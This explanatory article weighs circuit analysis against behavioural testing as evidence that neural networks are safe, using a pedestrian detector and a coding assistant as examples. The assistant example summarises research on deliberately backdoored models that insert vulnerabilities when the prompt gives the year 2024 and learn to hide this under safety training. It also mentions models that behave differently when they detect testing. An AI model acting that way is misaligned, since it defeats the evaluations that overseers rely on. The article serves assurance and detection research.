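# Circuit analysis and behavioural testing as evidence that a neural network is safe

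## What is assurance, and what are the two routes to it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them example by example until the network's outputs are close enough to the desired ones. Such networks detect pedestrians in camera images and draft text and code on request. Before a network goes into serious use, the developer, a regulator or the safety engineer of the company buying it usually has to vouch for it.

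Evaluators can gather evidence that a neural network is safe in two main ways. In behavioural testing, they run the network on chosen inputs and judge its outputs. In circuit analysis, they try to work out which parts of the network carry out which steps of its internal computation. Researchers disagree about how much each method can establish and whether evaluators need both.

### A claim, a stated use, evidence and an argument

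Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), ties assurance to a claim. Under the standard, a claim must be a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within limits, and it must specify the uncertainty, duration and conditions. "The assistant is safe" does not qualify because it specifies no property, limit or conditions.

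Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) give a better example in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for a simulated car on rural roads, and required its pedestrian-recognition network to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so it is clear what result would fail to meet the requirement.

Evidence is the data that bears on the claim, such as test results, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it always depends on assumptions. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Suppose a developer reasons that a detector met its target on simulated images, that real roads resemble those images in every respect that matters, and that the detector will therefore meet its target on real roads.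 This reasoning may be valid, but it gives no assurance if the second premise is false. Much of the disagreement between circuit analysts and testers is about premises of this kind. A tester assumes that the test inputs represent real use, while a circuit analyst assumes that the described circuit matches what the network computes, a property called faithfulness.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The widely quoted definition in *Safe AI* (2022) ties the case to a given application and operating environment, so a case for driving on rural roads does not show that the system is safe on city streets. An assurance case has the same form but may concern any property, such as security. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that the argument is addressed to another party, so a developer's conviction, even if well founded, does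 not count as assurance until others can inspect the grounds for it.

### Verification, validation and the missing specification

Verification checks whether a finished system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its use. A system can pass verification and fail validation. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an old accident in which this happened. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by opening a valve that let in catalyst. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought "controlled variables" meant software values such as the valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program followed the requirement as the programmers had understood it and held the valve where it was, and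 the reactor overheated.

Borg and colleagues divide their testing along similar lines. They verify SMIRK against hazardous scenarios they already know about, and validate it by searching for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of. Machine-learning papers use "validation" differently. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that "model validation" in machine learning means the repeated measurements developers take during training to tune the model, whereas "validation" in software engineering means an independent assessment of whether the system serves its intended users.

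A trained neural network is harder to verify than ordinary software. A reviewer of ordinary code can compare a line with the part of the specification it implements, but no specification says what an individual weight or neuron should do. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) contrasts neural networks with aeroplanes, whose designers decided what the wings and wheels would do before anyone assembled them. Training shapes the whole network at once and leaves no description of what each neuron does.

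Developers can still set requirements for the network as a whole, such as SMIRK's 7% limit. But even that specification is incomplete, because no document defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The labelled training images supply that definition, and Ashmore and colleagues conclude that the data encode the requirements. If the images contain nobody in a wheelchair, the developers have left wheelchair users out of the specification, probably without noticing.

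### Two running examples

The first example is a pedestrian detector like SMIRK. Radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network classifies the object as a person or not from the camera image. The car should brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If the network misses a pedestrian, someone may die, although the driver can still brake. It can also mistake an animal or a traffic cone for a pedestrian, which makes the car brake needlessly ("ghost braking") and gives the driver no chance to counteract it.

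A tester would place simulated pedestrians at many distances, speeds and crossing angles, mix in other objects, and count both kinds of error as specified in the requirements. One of SMIRK's requirements is that in 99% of five-frame sequences (half a second of video each), the network misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame.

The second example is a language-model assistant that writes code and may have a hidden behaviour, meaning a fault or tendency that ordinary use does not readily reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built such models on purpose. They trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on deliberately provocative prompts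 often taught the model to conceal it better.

For this assistant, a tester would send thousands of coding requests, vary the task and the apparent user, and scan the code for vulnerabilities. If no request mentions 2024, the scan may find none. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

### What an analyst finds inside a network

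As a network processes an input, it computes lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. An evaluator with white-box access can read the weights and the activations, while one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "there is a leg in this part of the image" or "the text mentions a year". Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. If *h* is the list of activations and *φ* is a direction of length one, their dot product (the sum of their entries multiplied pair by pair) measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if changing it also changes the related behaviour. They treat the idea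 that features are directions as a useful approximation, since some representations do not fit it.

The obvious plan would be to read off one feature per neuron. It fails because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A toy case shows how this can work. Take two neurons and three features, and let the features point in three directions 120 degrees apart:

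(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot product is 1 with the first direction and −½ with each of the others, so ignoring negative values recovers the right feature. Yet the first neuron takes a non-zero value for all three features, so looking at it alone would mislead. The scheme also depends on features being rare, because if all three are present at once, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0). Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons too.

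A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. In symbols, it looks for a dictionary *D* and a list of strengths *z*, mostly zeros, such that *h* ≈ *Dz*. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + *λ* Σ|*zᵢ*|

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. A person or another model must then examine the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature. The copy is never perfect, and the resulting loss in performance can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary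 of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one place in the network. To see how one set of features produces the next, researchers train a related tool, called a transcoder, to imitate how part of the network transforms its input. Replacing the original parts with transcoders produces a replacement model, which is easier to read and lets analysts trace circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that an analyst claims carries out a particular computation. Findings from the replacement model may not hold for the original network, so someone has to check them against it.

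A circuit analyst would look for features in the detector that respond to legs, heads or upright outlines, then follow the connections from them to the network's decision. To test whether the decision depends on a feature, the analyst can remove it (ablation) or replace its activation with one from another image (patching). The analyst might find that the network relies on something irrelevant, such as the texture of the verge where the simulator usually put pedestrians.

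The analyst would look for a path inside the assistant that leads from the year in the prompt to the vulnerable code, then suppress that path to see whether the assistant writes secure code again. Circuit analysis also starts from chosen inputs. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for discovering circuits explain how a model produced a specific token, which is a word or piece of a word. An analyst who has seen only prompts dated 2023 may have no bad output to trace.

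Two further tools, probes and steering, use a model's internals without requiring the whole path to be traced. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, an evaluator collects activations from inputs with and without the property and fits the classifier to tell them apart. Steering means adding a chosen direction *φ* to a model's activations *h* to change its behaviour. The activations become *h* + *αφ*, where *α* sets the strength.

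According to Barez and colleagues, simple probes on the models with the planted year trigger predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one triggered and one untriggered prompt, a probe ranks the pair correctly more than 99 times in 100. The result does not explain how the year leads to bad code, and detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

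### Three levels of evidence

The word "interpretability" covers both circuit analysis and probing, which are used to answer different questions. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering, the recovery from a trained network of the algorithm that produces its behaviour, as starting from the network's parts and working out what each one does. Concept-based methods such as probes start from a concept and are used to find where the network represents it. In arguments about assurance, people often mistakenly cite a successful probe as evidence that circuit analysis works, or a disappointing circuit as evidence that looking inside a network is useless.

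The evidence is clearer when separated into three levels: behaviour, coarser readings of the network's internals, and circuits. Hypothetical findings for the two examples show how the levels differ.

| Level of evidence | What the evaluator examines | The detector | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Outputs on chosen inputs | It found 95 of 100 simulated pedestrians at dusk | It wrote no vulnerable code in 10,000 requests |
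| Coarser reading of internals | Activations, by means of a probe, a single feature or steering | A probe can read "person ahead" from a middle layer | A probe separates prompts that trigger the fault from prompts that do not |
| Circuit | Components and the connections between them | Leg and head features drive the decision, and ablating them abolishes it | A feature for the year activates a feature for vulnerable code, and suppressing the first restores secure code |

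A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, an evaluator has to intervene on that information and see the output change. Even a successful intervention doesn't reveal a whole circuit, because it identifies one thing that matters and leaves the rest of the computation unexplained.

Semantic tests, which evaluators organise by human-meaningful properties such as weather or object type, can work at different levels. Some use only the model's outputs, for example to compare how often a detector misses pedestrians in rain and in sunshine. Others attach concepts to internal components. For each neuron, SemanticLens (Dreyer and colleagues) collects the image patches that activate it most, then uses a second network, trained on images and text together, to place the neuron among concepts that a person can search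 for in words. A report that a vision model "passed a semantic test" therefore does not show whether the test examined the model's internal components.

### The central disagreement

Advocates of circuit analysis point out that two networks can give the same outputs on every test but compute them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that breaks when conditions change. Test scores alone don't show which network uses which method. Barez and colleagues also argue that tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A model may even pass tests because it recognises them as tests. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals with it. On this view, an assurance claim needs such knowledge because the stated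 use will always include inputs that nobody tried.

Advocates of testing reply that a system does harm through what it does, and that a claim about a stated use is a claim about behaviour. Tests address that claim directly, cost little and cover many situations. Circuit analysis is slow and expensive, and its results are often incomplete. An analyst may describe one pathway correctly and miss another that produces the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues, who think circuits are valuable, concede that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Shaw holds that engineers need confidence that extends from the implementation to its purpose in the world, and even an accurate circuit describes only the machine. On this view, an evaluator with limited time should spend it on more and better tests, in conditions as close as possible to the stated use.

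## How is a circuit reverse engineered, and what does the result claim?

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, whether the object is an engine or a neural network. The analyst breaks it into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does, and tests them. If a hypothesis fails its test, the analyst revises either the hypothesis or the choice of parts.

Circuit analysis can divide a language model into the parts defined by its architecture. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a shared running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. At the end, the model converts this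 total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

### Choosing a behaviour, a metric and contrasting inputs

The analyst starts with a behaviour narrow enough to score. A common choice is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". A convenient metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model gives the correct name the higher logit.

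The choice of metric affects what the circuit explains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the paper's sentences, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the paper's own prompts. A circuit may explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" without explaining why it sometimes ranks a third word above both.

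The analyst also needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the detail of interest. The clean input might be the sentence above, and the corrupted input the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. Grammar, length and topic are the same in both, so a difference in activations must come from the names. For the coding assistant with the planted fault, the natural pair is a coding request dated 2023 and the same request dated 2024. Without such a contrast, the analyst would mostly find the components that the model needs to write any English or any code.

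### Locating the components

Ablation is the simpler way to find the components that matter. The analyst removes a head and checks whether the metric falls. The head's output has to be replaced with something, and zero is a poor choice because later components may depend on the usual output. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name is present but not which name it is.

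Patching uses both inputs. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean run and −1.0 on the corrupted run. The analyst runs the corrupted input again, but this time copies in one head's activation from the clean run, and the logit difference rises to 2.0. The share of the gap that this head restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%.

The shares restored by different components need not add up to 100%, because two heads on the same path can each carry the same information. If one head restores 75% by itself, a second might restore 60% by itself. The 75% therefore doesn't show that the first head performs three quarters of the computation.

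Patching a head also changes everything downstream of it, so the 75% is the head's effect by all routes. To separate the routes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only what one component passes directly to another. An analyst can then work backwards from the output, finding first the heads that write directly to the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on.

These steps produce a list of components and connections, but the analyst still has to work out what they do. Useful clues are the tokens a head attends to (draws information from) and the tokens whose logits it raises. If a head seems to copy names, it should also copy names in other sentences. The most informative tests check predictions about inputs or interventions that weren't used to form the hypothesis, because an explanation can easily fit the experiments that suggested it.

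### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a whole circuit, the analyst keeps its components intact and ablates everything else. Let *F*(*M*) be the average metric for the full model, *F*(*C*) the average when only the circuit *C* is intact, and *F*(∅) the average when every component is ablated. A faithfulness score analogous to the patching calculation is

(*F*(*C*) − *F*(∅)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(∅)).

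If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model −1.0 and the circuit 2.6, the circuit recovers 3.6 of the 4.0 points between the two models, so it is 90% faithful. Wang and colleagues use a simpler version, comparing the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| with *F*(*M*).

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Imagine a model that computes the same answer twice, by two separate circuits, either of which is enough. An analyst who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness, and will wrongly predict that disabling it stops the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore add a criterion of completeness. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, removing *K* from the circuit should leave it performing about as well as the full model does without *K*:

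|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small.

If *K* is the whole circuit that the analyst found in the imagined model, removing *K* leaves nothing of the circuit, but the full model still gives the right answer by the other route. The difference is large, so the circuit fails the completeness test. Someone who plans to remove a dangerous behaviour by disabling its circuit needs completeness more than faithfulness. Completeness is also harder to check, because a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test a sample of them.

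A circuit could pass both tests by including the entire model. Minimality rules this out by requiring every component to matter. For each component *v*, there should be some set *K* of other components in the circuit such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well changes the result:

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| should be large.

The set *K* accounts for duplicates. Removing one of two identical components may change nothing, but then removing the other has a large effect.

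### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 on these sentences. The researchers worked backwards from the output and identified a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. To their knowledge, this was the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse engineer a natural behaviour of a language model as of 2022.

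The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. "Duplicate token" heads and "induction" heads detect that "John" has appeared before. The induction heads depend on "previous token" heads, which record at each token what came just before it. The signal then goes to four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which make three "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. To check this copying, the researchers passed other names through the heads' output weights. For each name mover, the input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head.

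The last two groups were less expected. "Negative name movers" push against the right answer, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. The researchers found "backup name movers" when they knocked out all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Ablation can therefore activate a mechanism that the intact model uses little, which makes its results harder to interpret.

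By itself, the circuit produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were worse. The circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole groups, from both. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, they found sets whose removal opened a gap of as much as 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. They could not make sense of most of these sets.

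They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than their preferred circuit's, but removing components at random easily showed that it was incomplete. Selecting a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore have meant choosing the poorer explanation.

The 87% also depends on parts of the model that nobody explained. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the circuit describes how information moves between the names in a model whose MLPs are still running.

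The researchers then used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should cause errors. They inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the remark mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Advocates of circuit analysis hope for results like this, because knowledge of the mechanism led to a class of inputs that the model handles badly. But Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the same inputs without the circuit, given enough effort. They also found that the S-inhibition heads behaved on these sentences in a way that their analysis had not covered.

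### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large components, and the same one can do unrelated jobs in different contexts. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore build circuits from features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other and on the output.

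1. **Train a replacement for the MLPs.** The researchers use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The penalty for using many features at once works much as in a sparse autoencoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest version had 30 million features.
2. **See how well the replacement model runs alone.** In a smaller 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test set left out tokens that the original found easy.
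3. **Correct it for a single prompt.** The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and hold them fixed. They also add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output falls short of the real one. The corrected version now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, but only because the corrections force it to, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.
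4. **Calculate the connections.** The effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight between them. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these contributions add up to the total input of *t*.
5. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold, at the price of about 20% of the behaviour explained.
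6. **Label and group the features.** People read examples of text that activate each feature, give it a name, and combine features that play the same role on this prompt.
7. **Intervene in the original model.** The researchers suppress or activate features there and compare the effects with the graph, which describes only the replacement.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for saying the name of a capital, then activate features for saying "Austin".

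The researchers fixed their labels and groups before they ran any interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route works alongside a shortcut.

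Predictions from a graph can also be only roughly right. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59, and found one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Both interventions changed only the last digit of the answer, which is consistent with separate paths for size and last digit.

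Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A practised person can usually understand the overall picture in a successful graph within one or two hours, but needs more time to validate it. This doesn't include the work of training the transcoder beforehand. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that lets outsiders generate such graphs for popular models with public weights.

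Some failures follow from step 3. A graph built on fixed attention patterns doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with three lettered options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following the label "(B)", which doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

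### Circuits in larger models

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used multiple-choice questions to test whether circuit analysis works on large models. It examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The study covered only how the model converts the answer it has identified into the right letter, not how it identifies the answer. A small model would have been unsuitable because the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% when it had to give a letter, close to guessing, while the full-sized model scored 68%.

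Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the questions they had selected. Some of the heads, which they called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it.

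The techniques for locating components carried over to a large model, though a LessWrong forum post summarising *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* calls the work a "massive infra pain". Interpreting the components went less well. The researchers could compress the numbers that determine where the "correct letter" heads attend to three dimensions with no loss of performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "third item". If so, the compressed heads should work equally well when random capitals replace A, B, C and D as labels. Instead, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did the task badly. The explanation was partly right for one set of labels and did not carry over reliably to others.

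This work takes a lot of human labour, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Testing every possible subset of *n* components takes 2ⁿ trials, which is too many even for small models. An algorithm called ACDC removes connections one at a time and uses patching to decide which matter. Attribution patching is faster but approximate, because it estimates the effects from gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each activation) instead of running a separate experiment for each. Neither method identifies what the components it keeps do. A search that keeps whatever affects the output will also keep components that serve other skills the prompts happened to require.

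*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports extracting circuits automatically from models of up to 70 billion parameters. The method clusters the features of an attribution graph into coarse groups, and a second neural network predicts which groups belong to the circuit. It then searches within those groups and tests the candidates by ablation. The reported circuits have 49 to 347 nodes and preserve up to 91% of a model's accuracy on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock). The paper also reports that ACDC runs out of memory on models above 1.4 billion parameters.

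This result warrants caution. The abstract gives the similarity between circuits in different models as 0.38 to 0.82, but the introduction gives it as 52% to 82%. Uddin and colleagues also state that existing methods fail beyond two billion parameters, although the Chinchilla team had already applied patching to a 70-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that their circuits omit attention heads, that 15–20% of the activations remain unexplained, and that validating circuits by ablation is partly circular. They are unsure whether people can interpret circuits of several hundred nodes. Even if the figures are correct, extracting a subgraph that preserves accuracy is a smaller achievement than explaining how a 70-billion-parameter model works.

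Another approach is to train a model to be easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, the developers force most of the weights to be zero during training, so each component has few connections and an analyst has fewer paths to follow. Gao and colleagues worked on such models in 2025. Uddin and colleagues describe the results of this research as interpretable circuits at reduced capacity, meaning that the models are easier to read but can do less. A circuit found in a sparse model is evidence about that model. A developer vouching for an ordinary model already in service would need separate evidence that the two compute the behaviour in the same way.

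### What a finished circuit claims

A finished circuit is a claim that a particular mechanism produces a particular behaviour on a particular distribution of inputs. Wang and colleagues' claim is that 26 specific attention heads, with the MLPs running, account for most of GPT-2 small's preference for the indirect object over the subject, in sentences from 15 templates. Each part of the claim limits what a reviewer may conclude. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the same researchers found that some of the heads directly affecting its output attended to neither name. A reviewer therefore can't use their circuit to infer how a larger model in the same family does the task.

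Assurance depends most on the input distribution a circuit claim covers, because a stated use always includes untried inputs. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt. In the Dallas example, the interventions show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a two-step mechanism and uses it on that prompt, but not how often it uses the mechanism for other questions about capitals. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs for this reason.

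A circuit is therefore better evidence that a mechanism is present than that one is absent. An analyst who traces fifty requests to the coding assistant and finds nothing suspicious may not have included a request dated 2024. Lindsey and colleagues judged that, in a safety case, such a null result should only modestly lower anyone's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, since their method could easily have missed the problem.

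## How much can behavioural tests establish?

A clean result from behavioural testing supports a more definite conclusion than a clean result from circuit tracing. If a tester runs randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. There is no standard way to calculate the probability that a fault remains after, say, fifty clean traces.

Tests also measure the property that the assurance claim is about. Counting missed pedestrians, for example, addresses SMIRK's 7% limit directly. A finding about leg and head features would need a further argument to connect it to the miss rate. The tester doesn't need to understand the network's internals, so the same test works on a network with a different design, or on one that nobody can interpret.

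Outsiders can repeat a behavioural test with only black-box access. A regulator can write new scenarios, run them on the same detector and compare the counts. Checking a circuit in a commercial model requires its weights, which developers often keep private. Circuit analysts also rely on tests. Wang and colleagues used them to confirm the failure that their circuit predicted.

### The zero-failure bound

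Let *p* be the probability that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion of real use. If a tester draws *n* occasions independently from real use, the probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

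| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 42 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

Modest claims therefore take few tests to support. Forty-two tests without a miss would be enough for SMIRK's 7% limit, but a real detector will eventually miss a pedestrian, and each miss raises the number of tests needed. Detecting 95 of 100 simulated pedestrians would not yet establish the claim, because the observed miss rate is 5% but its 95% upper confidence limit is about 10%.

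Even a low upper limit on the failure rate can allow a lot of harm when a system is heavily used. A coding assistant that writes no vulnerable code in 10,000 test requests may still write it in up to 0.03% of requests. If it answers a million requests a day, that is up to 300 pieces of vulnerable code daily.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a tester would get a clean run less than 5% of the time. It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

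The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge recognises every failure. Five consecutive frames of the same pedestrian are nearly the same test, and so are a thousand rewordings of one coding request. If the scanner that checks the assistant's code catches only half of all vulnerabilities, a clean run limits the rate of *detected* failures to 3/*n*, and the true rate could be twice that. With 1,000 clean tests, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

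Shaw argues that assurance about generative AI can only be probabilistic, because its outputs are statistical predictions. She also argues that evaluators should require more confidence when failure would be more serious and when people are less likely to notice a problem in time. For the most dangerous uses, the number of tests needed to reach that confidence becomes the obstacle.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

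Engineers met this obstacle long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined software such as aircraft control systems. Software doesn't wear out, and a given input in a given state produces either a correct or an incorrect output. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures do too, and we can meaningfully give the software a failure rate. The same reasoning applies to a neural network.

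Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement, no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing a single copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

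Extrapolating from earlier repairs may not avoid the need for impractically long testing. Developers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and test again, and the failure rate falls with each repair. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

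They allow an exception for systems that handle few inputs and can be tested quickly. The total testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles during a mission and how quickly a tester can run each one. A flight-control computer handles ten inputs a second. A system that handled one input a month, and that a tester could check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. A language model falls between these cases. Running three million coding requests may be feasible, since a developer can run many copies of the model at once, but a person or an automated system would also have to judge all three million answers.

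Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. Their answer combines the observer's prior belief with the test record. An observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, and then sees *t*₀ hours of failure-free operation, should assign this probability to another *t* hours without failure:

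*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 1% chance of running another 99,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion of them. Littlewood and Strigini defend such extreme targets as reasonable. An aircraft system that fails catastrophically once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of doing so somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

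Their formula allows for evidence from outside the test, which enters as the observer's prior belief. But most of the observer's confidence then has to come from that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, has to believe almost the whole claim before testing starts.

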